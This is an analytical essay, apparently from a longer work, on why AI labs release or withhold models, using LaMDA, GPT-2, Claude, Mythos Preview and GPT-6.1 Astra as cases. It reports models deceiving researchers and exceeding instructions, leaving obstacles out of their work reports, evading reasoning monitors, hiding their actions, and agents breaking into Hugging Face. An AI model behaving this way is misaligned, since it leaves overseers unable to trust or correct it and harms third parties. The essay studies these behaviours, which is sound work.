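Google's refusal could not stop other companies from building chatbots, since it had published the Transformer design in 2017. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the danger in situations like this, where several groups can each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each makes its own estimate of whether the action would do good. If it would do harm, most may see this and hold back, but one overly optimistic group is enough to make it happen. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

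If each of N groups independently has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose five labs each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful chatbot. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases a harmful chatbot is about 41%. To lower that to 10%, each lab would have to cut its own chance to about 2%.

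None of the labs in this example is greedy or biased, so a harmful release by one of several labs is poor evidence that its builders were unusually keen to launch.

Resignations can make the problem worse. If researchers leave one of the five labs and found a sixth that is just as careful, the chance that at least one lab wrongly releases the chatbot rises to 47%. But people who quit because of a refusal are likely to favour release more than the colleagues who stayed. If their startup has a 50% chance of wrongly releasing the chatbot, the combined chance is 70%.

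| Labs able to release a harmful chatbot | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| One lab with a 10% chance of error | 10% |
| Five such labs, with independent errors | 41% |
| Five such labs and an equally careful startup | 47% |
| Five such labs and a startup with a 50% chance of error | 70% |
| Five such labs that always make the same mistake | 10% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose that each group consider what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. In one version of their model, a group that is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever it estimates the benefit to be above zero. If four groups could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation of the estimation error above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the problem shrinks when people allow for their own fallibility. On this view, Google's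 refusal should have made De Freitas and Shazeer less confident, because Google knew the chatbot as well as they did. But if they thought Google had refused because of advertising, they could infer little about the risk from its refusal.

The case differs from the model in three ways. The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, whereas Google had a search business to protect and the founders stood to get rich. It also assumes that groups make their mistakes independently. AI labs read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes, which would lower the chance that at least one goes ahead. But OpenAI's launch made Google more willing to launch, and in the model groups don't respond to each other.

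In the model, an action is also equally good or bad no matter who takes it. But ChatGPT, Bard and Character.AI were different products with different users, and the startup behind Character.AI never released LaMDA itself. A Google chatbot with better safeguards might have done less harm than the one its former employees built.

The 41% is the chance of a mistake only if the release would do more harm than good, and nobody has shown that about chatbots in general. If releasing LaMDA early would have been good for the world, Google made the mistake by holding it back. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform.

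The same arithmetic leads to too little action when any one group can block it. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. If five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of rejecting a good product, and one rejection is enough to stop it, the product has a 41% chance of being stopped. A large company can therefore be too cautious even while an industry of many labs is too reckless. A researcher might be right that the company is holding back too much and still make the industry's problem worse by leaving to start another lab.

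## What happened when other labs withheld a model?

Google refused to open LaMDA to outside users as its builders had asked, and two of the builders left. OpenAI and Anthropic have also withheld models, apparently with less trouble. The table compares four of their cases. The labs have explained at length why they withheld each model, but have said very little publicly about what its builders wanted.

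| Model | Who wanted it held back | What its builders wanted | Use still allowed | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | OpenAI, including some of the builders | Some publicly backed the delay | Smaller versions for everyone, larger ones for research partners | Nearly nine months | Little sign of misuse, and a copy made by outsiders |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Anthropic's leaders | Mostly unknown, though some founders were builders | Safety research, then a few business partners | About eight months | Rivals caught up in public |
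| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Anthropic | Unknown | Heavy use by staff, and cyber defence by partners | Nine weeks until a similar model went public | A new model with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | OpenAI's researchers and its head of safety systems | Unknown | Unclear | Seven weeks until its successor went public | A new model |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a version less than a tenth of its size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it let some research groups study the unreleased versions.

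Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who had built the model, co-wrote the announcement. They may only have been defending a company decision, as Daniel De Freitas may have been when he explained why Google wasn't releasing Meena. But they had less reason to be frustrated than he did, because OpenAI promised to discuss the policy publicly again within six months and they got scientific credit for the paper straight away.

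The loudest demands to release GPT-2 came from researchers outside OpenAI, who complained that the lab was seeking publicity and stopping them from checking its results. They hadn't built the model, so a lab can face considerable pressure unrelated to builder identity to release one.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI see how much each larger version added. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found its text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so doubling the model's size in the last step barely made its text more convincing. OpenAI also said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 of computing power, so a longer delay would have protected almost nobody.

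### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and could have launched it that summer, but used it for safety research instead. A few companies, including Notion and Quora, tested Claude privately before Anthropic offered it more widely in March 2023.

Dario Amodei's explanation for delaying Claude has changed in emphasis. In Perrigo's 2024 profile of the company, he wanted more time for internal safety tests. In 2026 he stressed the fear that launching Claude would start an arms race, and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. He may well have had both reasons, but a lab waiting for test results should launch when the results are good, while a lab afraid of starting a race should launch once somebody else has started one. In March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic said that the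 gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which fits the fear of a race better.

It is also hard to say how much longer than normal Anthropic waited. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, on the same day Anthropic launched Claude. People rarely describe GPT-4 as a withheld model, because OpenAI seems to have intended to release it all along. From the outside, though, a model still in testing looks much like one the lab has decided not to launch.

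Several of Anthropic's founders helped build Claude and owned a large part of the company, yet they delayed its release, giving up early users and probably a lot of money. This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which builders can hardly resist a launch. A weaker version could still be true, because nobody knows what the rest of the team wanted or how long they would have tolerated the wait if ChatGPT had never appeared.

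### Did Anthropic's policy require it to withhold Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check whether a model might damage its internal systems before giving it to staff widely. Later testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

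Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's abilities and safety tests, gives these skills as the main reason for not releasing the model to the general public. When the company announced the model on 7 April, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, but only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their makers' intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It also expected, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low if it released the model to everyone. It assessed hacking separately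 from these risks.

A critic can call this a failure of the policy, because a company could apparently have followed it fully and still sold the model to anyone. A defender can answer that no policy foresees every danger, and that Anthropic used its judgement about one the policy had left out. Either way, the decision didn't come from the policy. Colleagues' wishes can more easily influence a decision that depends on judgement, but in this case Anthropic still allowed less access than its rules permitted.

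Anthropic had recently loosened those rules. It had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February 2026, the month its staff started using Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The new policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its view of the risks. The company published one, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that it was due sooner.

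### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In early June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its partner programme, to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the new members included Samsung and NATO. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a wider release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. About a week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public.

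A more charitable explanation than a sudden change of mind is that Anthropic could launch sooner because it was willing to block more than it needed to. It had described the hard problem as making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers but precise enough not to hinder people who fix software. Fable 5's safeguards are less precise than that. They automatically send many requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, admitted in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that this would also catch some legitimate work.

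Anthropic describes Fable 5 as one form of a model newer than Mythos Preview. The other form, Mythos 5, has some safeguards removed and goes only to trusted partners. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, but anyone willing to pay could soon use a model much like it. This probably made the decision to withhold Mythos Preview easier for its team to accept than a permanent ban would have been.

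### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it said it was holding the model back because of concerns that its researchers had raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests it had also tried to deceive researchers, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports. (The Associated Press calls the decision a delay and Gangwar calls it a cancellation. OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra.)

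Of these cases, this is the clearest example of researchers holding back a release. But it's uncertain whether the people who objected had built the model or only tested it. If they had built it, the case supports the idea that pride in one's work can make people careful. If they were only testers, OpenAI deserves credit for listening to them, but we can learn little about builders from the case.

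In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public. The next company in the same position may have a weaker safety team or need the revenue more.

Holding the model back was also a fairly small sacrifice. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which offered much of a flagship's ability at a lower cost (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A team that had worked on the whole 6.1 family would therefore have seen some of its work reach users on time.

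A few weeks of limited access were enough to find and correct a problem in GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, had access to the new model by 26 October, four weeks after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when its outer layer of biological safeguards was switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November.

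It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra solved the problems that stopped GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Leaving out obstacles is a milder form of the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

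OpenAI's standard may therefore have been that a new model should behave about as well as the last one it released. Mowshowitz objects that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, so a new model may behave worse than the last one even if their scores are equal. A standard like this can also loosen over successive releases. If a lab let each new model misbehave 5% more often than the one before, the tenth new model would misbehave 63% more often than the model the lab started with.

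### Colleagues and partners as users

Mythos Preview had many users even while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. Anthropic reported in a risk assessment that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. The company's partners used it to look for flaws in software that many people depend on. For someone who wants their work to matter, these uses may be better than having a million people use the model for everyday questions.

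The builders also got recognition, far more than Ariely and colleagues' students got for their filed sheets. The system card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and, for the first time, includes a section of striking or amusing outputs that staff collected while trying the model.

Letting colleagues and partners use a model could make it easier to withhold from the public. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the eager builder counted an extra 4 points for seeing the model released and so accepted a risk of up to 7%. If colleagues and partners already provide 3 of those points, a general release adds only 1, the limit falls to 5.5%, and the builder agrees to hold back a model with a true risk of 6%. This access doesn't affect the optimistic builder's decision unless colleagues run into problems that change the builder's mind.

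The contrast with LaMDA fits the idea that a smaller audience can satisfy builders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's builders the outside users that Google had refused, and no departures like De Freitas and Shazeer's have become widely known. But LaMDA's builders had waited for years, while a model similar to Mythos Preview was public after nine weeks. Anthropic could also point to a specific danger that its engineers could check for themselves. It may employ more people who joined expecting to hold models back, and its staff had a financial reason to stay because the company was preparing to go public. Any of these differences could explain the lack of known departures, even if the smaller audience didn't satisfy the builders.

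Partners might also make builders keener on a general release. The fundraising callers in Grant's study worked harder after meeting someone who had benefited from the money. An engineer who hears that a partner used Mythos Preview to fix a dangerous flaw has a concrete reason to want every other company to have it too. GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos Preview all went to selected outsiders first, and in each case the lab later released the model or something similar to everyone. This is consistent with partner access making builders keener on release, but also with the labs having solved their problems or wanting the revenue. A lab could learn more by asking builders, before the first partners get access and again a month later, how soon they want a general release.

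### When the danger is the model itself

Whether internal use is a safe substitute depends on why the lab is withholding the model. The main fear about Mythos Preview was that attackers would use it. Most of Anthropic's staff have no wish to carry out attacks, so keeping the model away from strangers removed much of that danger. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that the model itself deceived people and went beyond its instructions, which it could do to OpenAI's own staff as easily as to a customer. Jain said the company wanted the model to be safe in its own testing as well as in users' hands, but OpenAI's public statement didn't make clear whether staff kept using it.

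Anthropic has described how a model used inside the company, with wide access to its systems, might tamper with those systems or with the company's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company judged this risk very low for Mythos Preview but higher than for earlier models. In rare cases, it had seen its models take actions that were clearly off limits, and in even rarer cases, a model seemed to hide what it had done. Anthropic also found some of the problems in its own safety processes only after staff had begun to use the model.

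OpenAI had not released one of its models, but the model still caused trouble outside the company. According to Fortune (2026), it and GPT-5.6 Sol both played key parts in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week after it happened. The company has since deactivated the unreleased model, which it has never publicly named.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raises another objection, that withholding Mythos Preview concentrated both power and risk. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a private company now had ways to break into almost all well-known software. Thieves also had a much stronger reason to steal the model's weights.

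Releasing the model wouldn't remove most of these dangers, because the lab's staff would keep using it. A release would spread the power more widely, but it would also give attackers the same tools. So the dangers of internal use are mainly a reason to keep that use brief and closely supervised, or to shut the model down, rather than to sell it.

Builders who are happy to have only colleagues as users might still push for early internal access, and the Mythos Preview timetable fits this. The review before wide internal use lasted a day, while the public waited another 15 weeks for a similar model. But even this review was stricter than Anthropic's earlier practice, and employees are a smaller and more trustworthy group than the public, so a shorter review for internal use may have been reasonable.

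### What else a lab gains by waiting

Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company that made it. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this for publicity with GPT-2, and the motive was stronger in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the two companies publicly disagreeing in August about whether they needed to slow down. The industry was under pressure over safety when OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, one day before both its annual developer conference and a planned meeting between AI executives and President Trump.

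A company can withhold a model for a good reason and still enjoy the attention. Anthropic found that Mythos could write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts this kind of specific danger with the vaguer worry about GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, though he thinks the caution was reasonable at the time.

Withholding a model also saves computing power. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. *Behold Mythos!* gives its price as $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes. That price may mean the model is expensive to run, in which case a wide release of Mythos Preview in April would have taken many chips away from research. But a company short of chips can charge more or limit each customer's use instead of withholding the model. A shortage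 also wouldn't explain why Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity, so saving computing power was probably a side benefit at most.

### Which withheld models the public hears about

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz wrote that it was the first model since GPT-2 that a lab had initially withheld from public use entirely. That leaves out the first Claude, which Anthropic kept from the public for months in 2022. The omission is understandable, because Anthropic didn't publicize that decision at the time. Even people who follow the industry closely count only the cases that labs announce or that someone reveals.

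Frustrated builders appear often in accounts of the LaMDA case but hardly at all in the others. Part of the difference probably comes from the sources. Journalists pieced together much of the LaMDA case from current and former employees, while the other cases come mostly from the labs' own announcements, and a company has little reason to mention an internal dispute in a system card. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have handled their builders better than Google did.

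This could distort the picture a good deal. Suppose labs withhold twenty models, and the builders accept the decision in ten cases and oppose it in the other ten. If the labs announce eight of the accepted cases and only one of the disputed cases leaks, the public hears of nine. The builders then appear to have accepted the decision 89% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

The cases aren't independent either. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 and later helped found Anthropic, so three of the four decisions involved some of the same people. Their willingness to hold models back may reflect their own beliefs more than how builders generally behave, and a lab with different founders might behave differently.

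The most serious problem for the hypothesis is that when builders persuade their managers to launch a model they would otherwise have withheld, the result looks like any other launch. A list of withheld models can therefore show that builders sometimes lose the argument or never start one, but it can't show how often they win. Measuring that would require records of models that labs nearly withheld and then released. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released within weeks of its first warning, may be one of these. OpenAI has explained which safeguards it added in that time, but outsiders don't know who inside the company asked for more time and who asked for less.

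## Who pushes for release: researchers, executives or the market?

Labs rarely publish the arguments that come before a launch. Outsiders can still predict how people would behave if one motive mattered most, then look for cases where that motive conflicted with the others.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The builders' own wish | Builders ask for a launch before their managers do, and resent a delay even when no rival is close | Builders ask for more time |
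| Staff shareholdings | Staff protect the company's value, especially before a share sale, and don't mind which product earns the money | Staff give up shares, or publicise dangers just before a sale |
| Executive ambition | Leaders fix the date and staff struggle to meet it | Leaders hold back a model that staff want out |
| Rivalry and investor demand | Launches follow competitors' launches, and people favour limits that bind every lab | A lab hurries when nobody is near, or opposes limits on everyone |
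| Sincere belief in the benefits | People welcome other labs' launches, and change their minds when the risks look worse | People are only keen on their own lab's launches |

Researchers and the market both pushed Google to release its chatbot. Two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, asked for a launch and Google refused, then changed its mind after ChatGPT appeared. The motives are usually harder to tell apart. Owning shares, for instance, doesn't always give people a reason to favour a launch, since a disaster could wipe out the shares' value.

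### A launch date set from above

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that some safety staff had felt pressed to rush tests for catastrophic risks. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A member of the testing team told the Post that they had completed the tests in one week, which was enough time, but admitted that the schedule was squeezed. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

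This is production pressure, and according to the Post, it came from the company's leaders. The launch date suggests that rivalry with Google also played a part. But the complaints came from people who cared about the testing. The builders of GPT-4o may have wanted the May launch as much as their bosses did, without needing to ask for it because their bosses were already pushing for it.

A rushed test can also make a whole company too optimistic. Suppose a model has a flaw that testers find once every four weeks on average. They have about a 63% chance of finding it in four weeks, but only a 22% chance in one week. Managers who read the results of the shorter test will probably think the model is safer than it is, even if they have no attachment to the model.

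Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned the week of the launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed in reply that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

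Leike blamed the leadership rather than the colleagues who built the products. He had a stake in the dispute because his team competed with others for chips, but he was also well placed to see who made the decisions. He soon joined Anthropic, which also sells models, so he doesn't seem to have objected to launches in general.

### The letter that brought Altman back

Six months before GPT-4o, OpenAI's staff showed that they could overrule the board. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within five days of his dismissal.

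The signatories chose a chief executive known for fast launches over a board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. One could read their letter as a vote for shipping, though they didn't ask for any model to be released. But many of them also had money at stake. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from about $29 billion earlier that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

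Microsoft had offered to match the pay of any employee who joined it, which made the threat to leave more credible and the financial risk smaller. Staff also had reason to fear for the work itself. They wrote that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Someone who had spent years on GPT-4 might have signed because they didn't want to see that work undone, the same reason that students in Ariely and colleagues' study lost heart when the experimenter took their Lego figures apart. Others probably signed out of loyalty, or because their colleagues had. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed after voting to dismiss Altman.

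It is almost impossible to tell these motives apart because over 90% of the staff signed. Separating them would require knowing whether people without shares signed less often, or whether researchers signed more often than lawyers, and too few people refused to make those comparisons.

The letter does show how much power staff have when they can all leave together and have somewhere to go. A petition without such a threat is much weaker. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that earlier in 2026 nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Google still made its agreement with the US military in April.

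### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

By November 2026, some of the strongest resistance to release came from inside the labs. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

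Employees who understood the consequences of releasing these models told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson added that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

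The employees feared a future decision, so their fear doesn't prove that executives had already overruled anyone. Two dozen people are also a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. Still, if builders nearly always wanted their best work released, a serious internal debate about never releasing it would be surprising.

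That debate can be reconciled with builder identity if builders don't need a release to feel successful. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Few products will match that success, and the builders of these models achieved it without any customers. They might therefore be happy to keep a model inside the company but much less happy to switch it off.

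### A request to slow everyone down

The largest public action by lab staff in 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. The signatories warned that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such development, but did not ask any lab to slow down yet.

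*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories from that day, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 were Anthropic employees and 330 were OpenAI employees. The total later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided slightly later figures by the number of staff on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

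The 3.3% of OpenAI staff who signed in 2026 is hard to compare with the more than 90% who signed for Altman. The earlier letter concerned an emergency when OpenAI was less than a tenth of the size, everyone knew about it, and most people's jobs were at stake. Many of those who didn't sign in 2026 may have agreed with the statement or never been asked. LinkedIn's totals also include sales and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

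Many of the signatories build models, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, and the people who lead pretraining systems and data at OpenAI. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder to find.

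These signatures are evidence against the idea that builders always want to go faster. They support rivalry as an explanation, because the signatories wanted limits on every lab and said that no company could risk stopping alone. They repeatedly blamed competition in the comments attached to the list. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen the pace pressure labs to cut corners on safety.

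Competition is also comfortable to blame, because nobody has to criticise a colleague or admit to enjoying the race. Signing the statement also took little sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, Dario Amodei signed it, and it didn't delay any launches. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they didn't want a pause. A builder could sign in support of slowing down the models of 2028 and still want this month's model released on time.

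The signatories also disagreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

The statement's timing is better evidence than its wording. In the two months before it, the US government had restricted several new models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. The builders of those models had just seen officials take away their users, yet more than 500 Anthropic employees asked the same government for more ways to slow AI down. That would be odd if losing users had mattered most to them.

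Executives changed their minds that summer too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that even executives who care little about safety may claim to care, because the researchers they want to hire do. If she is right, staff have a good deal of influence over what their leaders say, but possibly less over what those leaders do.

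### Leaving before the shares arrive

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes the public warning Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years working out how to train better models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he ought to have felt the pull toward deployment. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

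A former Anthropic employee told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left with no shares. He had worked there for four months, and employees need six before they receive any. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a value that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have made him a lot of money. He could more easily afford the loss because he still owned shares in OpenAI, but that doesn't obviously explain why he chose to leave.

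Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he expected it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. His account is better evidence of the mood at Anthropic than of any particular decision.

Two Anthropic employees who stayed then agreed with part of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both spoke out only weeks before the planned share sale, when staff who cared most about the price should have kept quiet. (A cynic might answer that stories about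 dangerously powerful AI attract investors, but a warning that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is a strange advertisement.)

Shares do matter to many others. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want to own part of Anthropic or OpenAI before it goes public, and that Amodei has worried about people joining for the money. The same researchers may also want influence over what gets built. That wish is close to builder identity, but it is more about which projects to build than when to release them.

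Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. But he worked on making models safe, so his departure is weaker evidence than Coxon's of what builders want.

That autumn, New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a commentary on the interviews, argues that they knew about the dangers when they joined, and that some joined because of them. They lost trust in their leaders, who listened carefully and promised changes that never came. Not all of them left over safety; some objected to military work, and others thought they could study AI's effect on jobs better from outside.

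People who resign in public are a poor sample of lab staff, because contented employees rarely give interviews about their jobs. But some critics may also stay silent, since Huxiu notes that a company may let departing employees keep their shares only if they promise not to criticise it. Shareholdings could then make a workforce look more enthusiastic than it is, even if they never changed anyone's opinion about a launch.

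### Who is left when worried staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called on safety-minded employees to quit. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepted that employees have real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He is also hiring for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

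The case against leaving is that the company would go on without its most careful people. Many of the safety researchers Benton knows feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that by continuing they may take part in enormous harm.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues for staying at the labs. SURA is his name for the view that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He would prefer a global pause on AI development, but wants a backup plan in case governments don't agree to a pause. Under that plan, the leading companies that take the danger seriously would pause development together for as long as their lead lasted, perhaps two months or six, and spend that time on safety research with the most advanced AI available. The plan needs good safety teams at the leading labs, and mass resignations would remove them.

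Departures could affect a decision about release even if no one changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 30 of whom would object to a risky launch. If the lab picks five at random to review it, there is a 16% chance that none of them objects. If half of the objectors have resigned and nobody has replaced them, the chance rises to 37%.

This matters only if objectors speak up and managers listen. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on trying to make their own work as safe as possible. An objector who does only that adds nothing to a review. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, so objectors who stay can influence a release. That happened more than two years after Leike left, which suggests that the company still had people willing to object after earlier resignations.

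The effect also depends on the job of the person who leaves. When a researcher like Coxon quits, the lab loses someone who was making its models more capable, whereas a safety researcher's departure removes a check on the lab. Benton tried to limit that loss by going to METR, where he can assess the companies from outside. A general call for safety-minded people to leave covers both groups, although departures by people who make models more capable seem much more likely to reduce risk.

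### One group of people or two?

Careful staff and keen builders can be the same people. Coxon built models and then quit over their dangers. Sun told 80,000 Hours that most people who work on making models more capable do care whether those models behave as intended, partly because badly behaved models are hard to sell. At OpenAI in 2024, though, the two groups were partly separate. Leike's team competed for chips, and safety testers worked to a date other people had chosen.

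Many researchers seem torn. According to Huxiu, Coxon's job at first felt much like other mathematical research, and he was happy to leave the philosophy to others. By the end, he was frightened of the models his colleagues were about to train. Penington feels a milder form of the same conflict, since his job is to find breakthroughs and he half wishes there were fewer of them.

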